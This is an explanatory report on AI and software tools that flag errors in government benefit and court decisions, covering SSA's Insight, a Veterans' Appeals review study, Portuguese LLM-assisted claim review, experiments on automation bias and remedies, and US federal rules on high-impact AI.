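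| Found the flags useful | 155 | 48 | 203 |
| Worked faster | 75 | 7 | 82 |
| No change in speed | 66 | 32 | 98 |
| Worked slower | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| Other answer about speed | 48 | 15 | 63 |

About 80 percent of users found the flags accurate. This is a share of users, so it doesn't measure precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. A user may call the flags accurate even if one in five is false, or call them inaccurate because they remember one infuriating mistake. Users also can't report errors that neither they nor the tool noticed.

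People who liked Insight probably replied at a higher rate. In the appeals office, 79 percent of the users who replied said they ran it on all or most of their cases, whereas the office's own study found that analysts used it 55 to 60 percent of the time. Use may have grown between the study and the survey, or enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. The 203 people who found the flags useful were 74 percent of the users who replied but 32 percent of everyone who received the survey.

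In the comments, one user said that Insight had not changed his speed or approach but had flagged problems in hearing decisions that he had missed. Another had found several legal errors in a decision that Insight had not flagged at all. Seventy-one users complained about the accuracy of the flags or said that the flags needed improvement, but only 55 had answered that the flags were inaccurate, so some people who generally trusted the flags still had criticisms.

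### Hearing offices and the missing figures on remands

SSA collected less information in the hearing offices, although its aim there was to reduce remands. Between April and August 2018, hearing-office staff ran Insight 6,636 times, including 2,877 times at the five sites that received it first. SSA recorded the runs and counted the flags, but it did not compare drafts that staff had checked with Insight to drafts they hadn't. It also didn't track whether the Appeals Council remanded fewer of the checked decisions.

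The Inspector General therefore could not determine whether Insight had improved the drafts or reduced remands. By the time of the audit, SSA had spent more than $3.4 million on the tool and had not estimated its maintenance costs.

SSA responded in February 2019 that Insight could not guarantee a reduction in remands, since many factors determine whether the Council sends a case back. That is true, but SSA could still measure Insight's effect on remands by comparing similar groups of cases. SSA planned to survey users again and compare the quality of decisions written with and without Insight. The Inspector General pointed out that it would also need to count remands.

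Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remand rates as limited. They gave no figures from SSA's internal studies of drafting in the hearing offices. It is still unknown whether Insight has changed the outcomes of claims or the number sent back on appeal.

### A random test of human review

The Board of Veterans' Appeals ran a program that allowed a much better comparison, although the feedback came from people instead of software. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The Board intended the program to measure accuracy and reduce reversals on appeal.

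Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used this selection as a natural experiment, in which ordinary events divide cases much as a researcher would. Neither the judges nor the attorneys chose which drafts to review, so the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been alike on average, and a clear difference in their later outcomes would be an effect of the review. SSA's comparison of Insight users with non-users offered no such assurance that the two groups were alike.

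The researchers examined nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Their estimates were precise, so a lack of data alone does not explain the result.

Two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, give more detail in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article on the website of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The attorneys identified inadequate reasoning one-sixth as often as the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims did in the same decisions, so by the court's standard their recall for this kind of error was about 17 percent at most. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court reversed or remanded three-quarters of them. Veterans are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so this figure can't be applied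 to all the decisions the attorneys approved, but it does show that they approved many that the court would not.

Most selected drafts also led to no feedback. The Board usually reported an accuracy rate of 91 to 95 percent, which suggests that the attorneys found errors in 5 to 9 of every 100 drafts. Even if every memorandum had prevented a reversal, the share of reviewed decisions that the court reversed could have fallen by at most 9 percentage points. The study is therefore better evidence about the program as a whole than about how judges respond to a memorandum.

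Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue from internal records that the program was probably ineffective by design. The team of attorneys that looked for errors also produced the accuracy rate that the Board cited in its annual reports and at congressional hearings, and every error they identified lowered that rate. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), a related study of three agencies, Ames and colleagues describe deep tensions in agencies' goals for quality assurance.

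An agency could create the same problem with software. If it publishes the share of drafts without flags as a measure of quality, its managers have a reason to switch off the checks that find the most errors. Software has the advantage of checking every draft and applying the same rule each time, but a program that detects few of the errors that reviewing courts care about will have little effect on reversals.

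Judges' workloads may also have limited the program. According to Ho and Marcus, a judge at the Board must decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical file contains thousands of pages. The judges who received the attorneys' memoranda had very little time to reopen a case. The study can't separate the effect of workload from that of the attorneys' leniency.

A memorandum might also have corrected an error that no veteran would have appealed. Ho, Marcus and Ray note that the study found errors to be about as common in decisions that nobody appealed as in decisions overall, so there were many such errors to correct. Even so, the program did not reduce reversals, which was one of its stated goals.

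The Board has continued to check a monthly random sample of drafts. A later review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), *VA Disability Benefits*, found shortcomings in how the Board calculates its accuracy rate. In an update on its recommendations, GAO describes a planned monthly report that would show judges which of their decisions the court had remanded. GAO was keeping the recommendation open until the Board provided examples of these reports and a plan for finding the causes of common errors.

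### Reviewing claims for home improvements in Portugal

A more recent deployment used a language model to decide which details reviewers needed to check. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, describe two systems they built for Portuguese funding programs. One program reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements, such as new windows or solar panels. It received about 80,000 applications, averaging eleven documents each, and a reviewer had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for every application.

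The system checks the applicant's claims, not a draft decision. A language model, GPT-4o, extracts details such as the amount on an invoice, and the software compares them with what the applicant entered on the form. It marks items that match "No Verification Needed" and items that don't "Manual Check". For example, if an applicant claims €1,254 and the invoice shows €1,323, a reviewer has to look into it. About 10 percent of documents were in formats the system could not process, and it notified reviewers to check those themselves.

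Marques and colleagues report that reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1 percent and that total evaluation time fell by more than two months. They also say the average time per application fell by more than 20 percent. That would be a slightly larger improvement, because a 20 percent cut in time allows 25 percent more applications per hour. The gain is substantial on either measure, and the system cost about 9 cents per application.

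The researchers tested the system on 200 applications, which involved about 7,000 separate checks, and concluded that about 76 percent of the checks needed no human verification. This figure does not measure how many checks reviewers actually skipped. It includes outputs with errors that a reviewer should recognize at once, such as a misplaced digit, so it assumes that reviewers still read the outputs with some care.

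The system was accurate in 88 percent of the checks, and most of its mistakes were minor or false flags. Marques and colleagues say that missed errors, which they call "false positives", were rare, but even rare errors can add up in a program this large. At 35 checks per application, 80,000 applications involve 2.8 million checks, and reviewers might skip 2.1 million of them. If one skipped check in 1,000 hid an error, the program would miss about 2,100 errors, while the test would have contained only about five. Human reviewers also miss errors, especially on a checklist of 80 items, so the system might still be an improvement. The researchers don't report the reviewers' own miss rate, which one would need to know whether it is.

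The test sample also differed from the real caseload. The researchers divided it evenly among the types of improvement, but two of the five main types, thermal insulation and water efficiency, made up less than 2 percent of real applications. When choosing a model, they gave priority to avoiding false flags, because each one creates extra work. This is understandable in a program with a large backlog, but it may have led to more missed errors.

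The researchers then compared the program before and after it adopted the system:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to applicants for clarification, per application | 2.13 | 2.05 |
| Share of applicants who appealed | 25.8% | 20.4% |

Marques and colleagues suggest that reviewers made fewer mistakes and became more consistent, so fewer applicants had reason to appeal. That may be right, but the study had no comparison group. Reviewers had been working on the program before the system arrived and would have gained experience without it. The later applications may also have been simpler, and some of those applicants may have had less time to appeal before the researchers counted the appeals.

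Fewer appeals could be a bad sign, since applicants who wrongly receive money do not appeal. If the system led reviewers to approve some claims they would previously have questioned, both figures in the table could fall even though decisions had become less accurate. Approval rates from before and after the system was introduced, together with an independent check of some approved claims, would help settle this, but the study includes neither.

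The other system helped reviewers assess companies that wanted funding to expand abroad. It summarized applications of more than 50 pages, checked for inconsistencies and suggested scores for some sections. Reviewers had summarized 50 older applications without help, and the similarity between their summaries and the model's averaged 0.77, where 1 means a near-perfect match. For 11 new applications, where reviewers could see the model's summary first, the average was 0.99.

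Marques and colleagues treat this as evidence that the tool helps to standardize reviews. A score that close to 1 more likely means that reviewers kept the model's text almost unchanged. They may have read it carefully and agreed, or copied it to save time, and the score would be the same either way. On a different task, classifying the companies' planned activities, the model agreed only about 70 percent of the time with reviewers who had worked without it. Reviewers working alone can reach different answers from the model, so near-perfect agreement after they have seen its output is not good evidence that the output was right.

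Reviewers of the home-improvement claims disagreed about the tool. Those who had helped develop it valued it highly. Among those who started using it later, many experienced reviewers found it very useful and estimated that it saved them up to 40 percent of their time. Others struggled to use it or lost confidence after seeing it make mistakes, though these were typically minor errors or false flags. The average measured gain was about half the highest estimates, which is a reason to be cautious about Insight users' impressions of their own speed too.

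### Where things stand in 2026

Public records show that Insight continued past its trial period, but they contain few newer results. The Social Security Administration listed it in January 2024 as software for adjudicators at the hearing and appeals levels, and the federal data catalogue's entry for *INSIGHT* was updated in March 2025. Both entries describe the tool's purpose but give no figures on accuracy, use or remands, and neither shows whether staff still use it in 2026.

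SSA now calls its AI systems "super intelligence." Its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security* has a downloadable inventory of current and planned uses, a strategy, and a compliance plan. The page itself contains no performance results for any system.

SSA's newest project of this kind began in October 2024 and includes flagging possible problems in the reasons for disability decisions. The Technology Modernization Fund lists it as active and on schedule, with a $1.98 million budget, of which SSA has committed about $1.52 million. The project's summary includes predictions of shorter processing times and thousands of saved work hours a year, but no measured results. Hearing offices' answers about speed in the Insight survey are a reason to test these predictions.

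SSA is still developing its wider AI strategy, and in August 2026 it asked outside organizations for advice. The *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) covers how to choose projects, recruit specialists, build infrastructure, train staff and govern the systems. SSA also invited case studies from other agencies and industry. The request does not mention Insight.

Few agencies elsewhere have published outcomes for comparable tools. The Portuguese systems had been in use for just over three months when Marques and colleagues described them, so their results, like SSA's, come from early in deployment.

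## When adjudicators defer too much

Adjudicators defer too much to an error-flagging tool when they follow a wrong flag, which psychologists call a *commission error*, or miss a problem because the tool did not flag it, an *omission error*. Most research on these mistakes concerns software that predicts behavior or recommends an outcome. The experiment closest to legal error-checking is the trial of the Default Assistant, the tool that checks debt collection filings for the Los Angeles court.

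### The Default Assistant trial

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training, and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Participants had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met each of the seven legal requirements. Everyone had the same files and checklist, but the aided group also saw the assistant's answers and the quotations behind them.

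Participants with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement (about 94 percent, up from 88) and 25.9 percent faster (about 37 seconds per requirement, down from 49). Accuracy improved most on requirements that meant searching several pages for a date, an address or an amount, where checking a quotation is quicker than finding one.

Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections. The published rates imply that, over 204 case reviews, unaided participants missed 22 of 89 defects and wrongly rejected about 145 sound items. Over the same number of reviews, aided participants missed 14 and wrongly rejected about 75. The Los Angeles court, by contrast, rejects too few requests. It rejected none of the 92 in one of the researchers' samples, although six had defects serious enough to bar judgment. The trial is therefore good evidence that the assistant leads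 cautious students to reject fewer sound filings, but weaker evidence that it would help busy staff find defective ones.

In a study by Worledge and colleagues, participants caught most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some of them. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting cases where participants with the assistant accepted a wrong answer about a requirement that participants without it had judged correctly. Such cases were few for any one requirement but appeared across requirements. Participants still gained more by accepting correct answers than they lost by accepting wrong ones.

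Participants also rejected some good advice. Based on the accuracy rates, the assistant gave roughly 100 wrong answers and aided participants gave about 90. If participants caught more than half of the assistant's mistakes, they repeated fewer than 50, so at least 40 of their own mistakes came from overruling a correct answer. Distrusting the assistant too much may therefore have caused nearly as many mistakes as deferring to it too much. On one requirement, whether the plaintiff had requested more than the complaint allowed, the assistant alone was right 93 percent of the time and aided participants were right 91 percent of the time.

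Court staff might respond differently from the students, who were new to these cases. Staff often have months of experience with them. They also spend about four minutes on a case and don't work from an explicit checklist. The experiment lasted four hours, which is too short for people to form habits. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court to find out how staff use the tool over time.

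The task also differed from checking a draft decision. The students reviewed documents that someone else had written, so they had no reason to defend the text. Decision writers may be more inclined to dispute a flag on their own draft. The tools differ too, since the Default Assistant gives an answer on every requirement, while Insight reports only possible problems.

### Wrong advice in other settings

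In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias, since participants were willing to override the algorithm and did not follow it more than the expert.

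The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype is called *selective adherence*. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

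Selective adherence would be hard for an agency to notice. A reviewer who believes that many claimants exaggerate their pain might accept a weak flag on an award and dismiss a strong one on a denial, yet have an ordinary overall acceptance rate.

Child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect, and a program shows them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. The program labelled the riskiest calls "mandatory" to investigate, though a worker could close one with a supervisor's approval. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 17 months in which a software fault sometimes made the program display the wrong score, which allowed a test on real cases of how workers responded to wrong scores.

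Workers investigated 57 percent of the calls that had received this label by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all calls with the label. Not all of the investigations of mislabeled calls reflected undue deference, since workers investigated about 45 percent of calls overall and would have investigated some of these without the label. The corrected score was also only a prediction, and a call with a moderate score might still have deserved a visit.

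Teachers in one experiment corrected an overly harsh score less fully when they thought it came from AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the participants were active teachers in Greece. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22 percent further from the objective rating with the AI label than with the human label. For example, if marks ended up 10 points too low with the human label, they would end up about 12 points too low with the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

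Judges seem less inclined to defer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, describes the first randomized field trial in this area, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges deciding whether to release people before trial received a risk assessment in some cases but not others. They followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but their error rates did not change significantly. They might have made most of the same decisions without the assessment, so the 70 percent figure does not measure deference. The review concludes that existing evidence does not suggest over-reliance, although the research covers only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States.

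Rejecting advice can also be a mistake. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that American judges often depart from algorithmic advice and argues that they typically make worse decisions when they do. It also cites evidence that police have followed incorrect advice they were free to reject.

*Man and machine* gives examples of good and bad overrides. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm by using relevant details such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though addresses are weak predictors of misconduct. In Virginia, when judges departed from sentencing advice, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences.

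Officials' accounts also suggest that simple deference is uncommon. Snow interviewed frontline public officials about algorithmic tools in *From satisficing to artificing*. Most commonly, they combined the tool with their own judgment. Some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. But people may not notice when advice has influenced them, so interviews probably understate deference.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on drug prescribing in which software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. These false alerts increased prescribing errors by 56.9 percent. A false prescribing alert is more like a mistaken flag on a draft decision than a risk score is, because both warn of a specific mistake in something the user is about to approve. However, the effect may differ in size for adjudicators,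 because legal findings and drug choices require different knowledge.

### Why the results conflict

One explanation is that the studies use different tasks. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle discover the relevant fact, such as a fault in an aircraft. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject software after seeing it make mistakes, has mostly been found in forecasting, where every method will sometimes be wrong. Error-flagging is closer to diagnosis, so results from bail decisions, which depend on forecasts of what defendants will do, may understate how readily adjudicators accept wrong flags.

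People also need evidence that could reveal a tool's mistake. The call workers in Allegheny County had heard the allegations and could look up a family's history in the agency's data system, even when the program miscounted it. In the Dutch experiments, contradictory evidence appeared beside the prediction. A decision writer who receives a flag about an obscure policy may have no such evidence at hand.

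In Catalonia, by contrast, prison officials use a system called RisCanvi that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending and lets officials confirm or modify the rating. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2 percent of the time, although just 18 percent of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend, a figure the system does not display. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all ratings and the second only high-risk ones. The low rate of disagreement could reflect heavy deference, but officials could also have good reason to agree with nearly all ratings if most prisoners receive low ratings that turn out to be right.

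Experience has mixed effects. The call workers had learned to assess calls before the agency introduced the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this may have helped them notice mistakes. But the Greek teachers, who were also professionals, corrected harsh marks less fully when the marks seemed to come from AI. Knowing a subject well may not be enough without practice at finding software's errors.

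Workload also affects how much adjudicators defer. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking complex tasks and time pressure to over-reliance. The students in the Default Assistant trial had more than twice as long per case as court staff, and participants in online experiments usually have no backlog. An SSA judge with 500 cases a year may accept a flag because they have no time to check it, and more training about automation bias would not solve that problem.

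People may also accept wrong advice because it agrees with what they already believe. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment on bail predictions in which participants followed an algorithm more readily when it rated Black defendants as high-risk or white defendants as low-risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of clerical errors in Maryland sentencing recommendations, which found that judges tended to follow errors that made the recommended sentence for a violent offense too short but discounted those that made it too long. An average across all cases can hide these differences.

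*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents mathematical models in which judges' responsiveness to advice depends partly on how researchers set up the study. People also tend to stay consistent with their earlier decisions. If the same judge receives advice in some cases and not others, habits formed in the advised cases might affect decisions in the others. Decisions in the two groups would then look more alike, and the researchers would underestimate the advice's influence.

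These explanations fit the evidence, but most come from comparing studies that differ in many ways at once. To learn how much workload matters, for example, researchers would need to give similar adjudicators the same flags and vary only the time they have.

### Trusting silence

Users can check a false flag, but when a tool misses an error, nothing prompts them to look for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of pilots in highly automated cockpits, who may rely on automatic warnings instead of watching for problems themselves.

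The fault in Allegheny County is the closest evidence from a public agency, because it also made some scores too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. When a call should have been labeled "mandatory", workers were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

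Later outcomes support the workers' choices. Among investigated calls in the same score range, more than half of those with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others. The workers evidently used good information of their own.

This is encouraging, but a low score is different from a report with no flags. The call workers had to think about every call to decide whether to investigate it, whereas a judge who sees an empty Insight report can sign the decision without further thought. The call workers had also just spoken to the caller, while the judge may have held the hearing weeks earlier.

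In the Default Assistant trial, the closest equivalent to silence is a wrong "Satisfied". Aided participants missed fewer defects overall, so there is no sign that these answers did harm on average. For individual requirements, the numbers are too small to show whether the assistant helped or hurt. Aided participants missed 7 of 19 defects in the debtor's address, compared with 6 for the unaided group, and both groups missed 3 of 6 defects in the chain of ownership. The assistant also supports each "Satisfied" with quotations that the user can check, whereas an empty report gives the user no reason to reopen the file.

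Medical imaging has a similar division of work. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a scan, and the doctor is still responsible for examining the rest. Research on breast screening suggests that doctors using such software can be more likely to miss cancers the software did not mark. A decision writer could make the same mistake by checking only the flagged paragraphs.

The harm from deferring too much to the tool depends on how much of the draft the adjudicator would have read without it. Agencies with heavy caseloads probably have some judges who read every page and others who never had time to.

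### Loss of skill

People who rely on a tool for a long time may become worse at working without it, which doctors call *deskilling*. Early research on colonoscopy suggests that doctors who get used to AI assistance may find fewer growths when they work without it. Such research usually compares doctors' results before and after they start using a tool, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the difference.

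For an agency, the problem would appear in cases the software cannot check. For example, Insight could not process partially favorable decisions in its early years. A writer who had come to depend on it to find contradictions might miss more of them in those decisions. The writer's overall error rate could still fall because of improvements elsewhere, so managers might not notice.

Newer staff may never develop the skill to spot a tool's mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who joined Allegheny County after the score was introduced would be as good at catching its errors as those who joined before. The same question applies to decision writers who learn the job with a tool already checking their drafts.

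A tool could also improve writers' skill. If a flag explains the problem and links to the relevant policy, a writer who corrects the same mistake several times may stop making it. This is more likely if the writer works out the correction than if the software supplies it. Telling which effect is larger would require long-term data on the same writers, with and without the tool.

The evidence on how reliance changes over time is also mixed. *Man and machine* reports that in Virginia the algorithm's sentencing advice became less influential over time, which suggests that judges do not necessarily become more deferential. A newer trial, registered as *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* and planned for June 26 to September 1, 2026, is designed to test whether helpful advice makes people too trusting later. One group receives good AI advice on two cases, while the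 other works unaided. Both groups then answer a third case on their own, see plausible but misleading advice, and can change their answers. If the first group moves further toward the bad advice, the earlier good advice may have made its members less careful.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations don't reliably help people reject wrong advice. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to follow incorrect recommendations. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and it may not describe how the software reached that answer. The same researchers cite more promising results for explanations that let people check the answer against evidence, which is why the Default Assistant quotes the case file.

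Suppose a tool flags the draft decision in Ms. Reyes's case with a note that her psychiatrist reported poor concentration. If the note explains why poor concentration normally affects work, it could persuade the judge even if the psychiatrist never reported the problem. A link to the exact sentence in the psychiatrist's report lets the judge check within seconds, but the judge may still need to read the rest, because the psychiatrist might have written in the next sentence that her concentration improved with treatment.

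The Default Assistant trial measured the effect of the whole tool. It does not isolate the benefit of quotations, because all aided participants saw them. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to add a group that received the same answers without quotations.

Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 206 law students analyzed legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting relevant passages cut their time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The result supports directing readers to the original text, but it does not show that highlighting helps them notice the software's mistakes.

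Another remedy is to make people reach their own judgment before they see the advice. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two online experiments modelled on RisCanvi. In one, 150 people from Spain judged whether defendants were guilty in three invented criminal cases. Participants saw incorrect assessments, supposedly made by an AI system, either before or after giving their own verdicts. Across the experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it first.

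One possible reason is *anchoring*, where a person starts from the first answer they see and adjusts too little. Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, participants predicted how defendants would behave before trial, and were most accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. In the other, participants chose ingredients to replace in a meal, and those who answered before seeing wrong AI advice followed it less often. But answering first did not entirely prevent people from following wrong advice.

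None of these participants were adjudicators, and most of the experiments involved brief tasks. Judging first also takes more time, and people who have committed to an answer may resist correct advice. *Man and machine* describes an experiment in which participants changed only 7 percent of their predictions after receiving algorithmic advice. According to Agudo and colleagues, these participants had answered first and knew that the program was right 68 percent of the time. Their reluctance might have been reasonable or excessive.

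The benefit of reviewing a draft before seeing the flags can depend on the tool's precision. In an invented example, people who see flags immediately accept 90 percent of correct flags and 40 percent of false ones. Those who review the draft first accept 75 percent of correct flags and 15 percent of false ones. The table shows how many of 100 flags each group would handle wrongly.

| Precision of the flags | Flags seen first | Own review first |
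|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 16 | 23 |
| 40 percent | 28 | 19 |

The more independent reviewers make fewer mistakes when flags are imprecise, but more when flags are precise, because they dismiss too many correct flags. The calculation leaves out errors that the tool misses, and an independent review might catch some of those at either level of precision.

Warnings about AI error may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments on medical decisions. In one, they told participants how often the AI was wrong, framed as either its accuracy or its risk of error. For example, the same tool can be described as "right 80 percent of the time" or "wrong 20 percent of the time". Emphasizing the risk limited the influence of biased advice more than emphasizing accuracy did. Such a warning costs an agency little, but staff who see it every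 day may stop noticing it.

Working conditions probably also affect how much adjudicators defer. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility for algorithmic decisions in organizations, cites research in which lower mental workload reduced automation bias. It adds that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information. An agency could therefore reduce deference by giving adjudicators time to check serious flags and requiring them to explain their decision whether they accept or reject a flag.

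Public opinion may not put much pressure on agencies to ensure careful review. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about decisions by humans, by algorithms, and by humans who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants saw purely algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones, but adding a human reviewer removed the overall difference, even when the reviewer checked very little. The experiments measured perceptions, not how judges behave.

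When a case is missing facts, a tool can identify them instead of offering a confident answer. This should help by giving the adjudicator a question to ask. Afane and colleagues argue that people can identify and override wrong advice only when the software clearly signals uncertainty. That seems too strong, since the workers in Allegheny County overrode many mistaken scores without any such signal. Afane and colleagues tested the accuracy of the AI systems, not whether adjudicators make better decisions with this kind of output.

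There is still little research on how these remedies work in daily practice. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), an article about the experiment with teachers, lists among its subjects for future projects simple, low-cost changes to the way educators use AI.

### Do flags invite less deference than recommended outcomes?

Judges will probably defer less to flags than to recommendations. A recommendation to deny a claim combines many findings, and a judge has to review all of them to know whether it is right. A flag usually concerns one point, which the judge can often check quickly, and the judge still decides what to change.

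Timing may also keep judges from deferring too much. Insight checks a decision after someone has drafted it, so the judge has already reached a conclusion, as in the experiments where people gave their own answer before seeing advice. This protects decision writers less, because they did not make the findings, and appeals analysts less, because they could run the tool before reading the decision.

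On the other hand, a flag may be more persuasive than a recommended outcome because it is specific. A judge can see a recommended outcome as a judgment call and disagree with it, but a notice that the draft omits a required finding sounds like a fact. The notice may also seem to be backed by agency policy. The false prescribing alerts concerned specific mistakes, and they still caused many errors.

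Assuming that anything a tool doesn't mention is correct may be a greater danger when the tool flags errors than when it recommends outcomes. A recommended denial raises the question of whether the claimant is disabled, which may lead the judge back to the medical evidence. Flagging two errors, as in Ms. Reyes's case, encourages the judge to fix those two and stop.

Flags about facts that a person can quickly verify probably lead to less undue deference than recommended outcomes do. The argument is much weaker for flags that depend on a difficult legal rule, and it does not apply to errors that the tool misses. None of the experiments described above gave one group a flag and another group the same information as a recommended outcome. None tested adjudicators on their own drafts or measured how carefully they read a decision after seeing a report with no flags.

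## Legal rules on advisory tools

Legal rules on advisory software usually depend on whether the software gives advice or makes a decision. Under one approach, a tool is advisory whenever an official has formal authority to make the final decision. Under another, the answer depends on how much the tool's output affects the result. The second approach is harder to apply because officials may routinely follow a tool while keeping the power to reject its output.

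A case in which a judge rejects a correct flag is a useful test of these rules. Suppose the tool flags the age rule in Ms. Reyes's draft denial because SSA's case system lists her birth year as 1969. The judge has seen an old clinic record that lists 1971 and assumes the case system is wrong, so the judge dismisses the flag and signs the denial without mentioning the conflict. Her birth certificate later confirms 1969, which means the correct rule would have required an award.

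### The "high-impact" test in the United States

The main federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to agencies in April 2025. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), defines AI as "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These interests include civil rights and access to critical government services.

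A tool can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, such as a judge who signs it. But AI can contribute to a benefit decision without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for that decision.

AI used to decide requests for critical federal benefits is on a list of uses presumed to be high-impact. An official who concludes that a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact AI must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can revisit the conclusion. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons, as far as law and policy allow.

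There is a good argument that Insight's flags are not a principal basis for decisions. The denial in Ms. Reyes's case rests on the clinic record, and the flag weighed against denial. If the judge had accepted the flag, checked the birth certificate and awarded benefits, the basis would have been the certificate and the age rule.

The argument is weaker if staff accept flags without checking them. If a writer changes the age rule because the tool flagged it, and the judge signs without looking at the evidence, the change has no obvious basis other than the flag. A tool could therefore become high-impact because of how people use it, even if the software stays the same. Agencies must reassess high-impact AI after a significant modification, which can include a change in the conditions of use. But this duty applies only to tools already classified as high-impact. If staff gradually stop checking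 the flags from a tool classified as low-impact, the agency could easily overlook the change.

The memorandum's definition of AI also excludes software that follows only human-written rules, and the memorandum applies only to the AI functions of a system, not the whole system. If the age check uses only fixed rules, it could fall outside the memorandum, even though its flag would have reversed the result for Ms. Reyes. A check that uses a classifier to look for mental limitations would count as AI, even if correcting the errors it found rarely changed the outcome.

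The Social Security Administration (SSA) reported 33 AI uses for 2025 and classified 9 as high-impact, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent compilation of OMB's data. These totals do not show how SSA classifies Insight, which readers would have to check in SSA's own inventory.

### Disagreement over "principal basis"

Agencies have often relied on the phrase "principal basis" to classify a use as lower-risk. The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. It found that agencies had removed the higher-risk label from 32 of them, more than half because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies kept a higher-risk label on another 175.

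Agencies across the government listed 110 AI uses that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventories, calls the definition of high-impact "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, says it can be hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and that some officials may use the phrase as a loophole. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

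Friedler's test would cover almost every error-flagging tool, including one that only finds mistyped dates. That would prevent agencies from avoiding the rules by calling a tool advisory, but it would also impose the same duties on trivial checks.

The phrase "principal basis" already appeared in the Biden administration's definition of "rights-impacting" AI, which the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) quotes. However, Brookings describes the 2024 reporting rules as covering uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. A flag could significantly influence a decision without being its principal basis, so an error-flagging tool would more easily have fallen under the 2024 rules.

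### What a high-impact classification requires

For high-impact AI, Vought requires agencies to:

- test the tool before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- assess its expected benefits, data, costs and effects on people's rights, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
- monitor its performance and look for harmful effects
- train and assess the staff who use it
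- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

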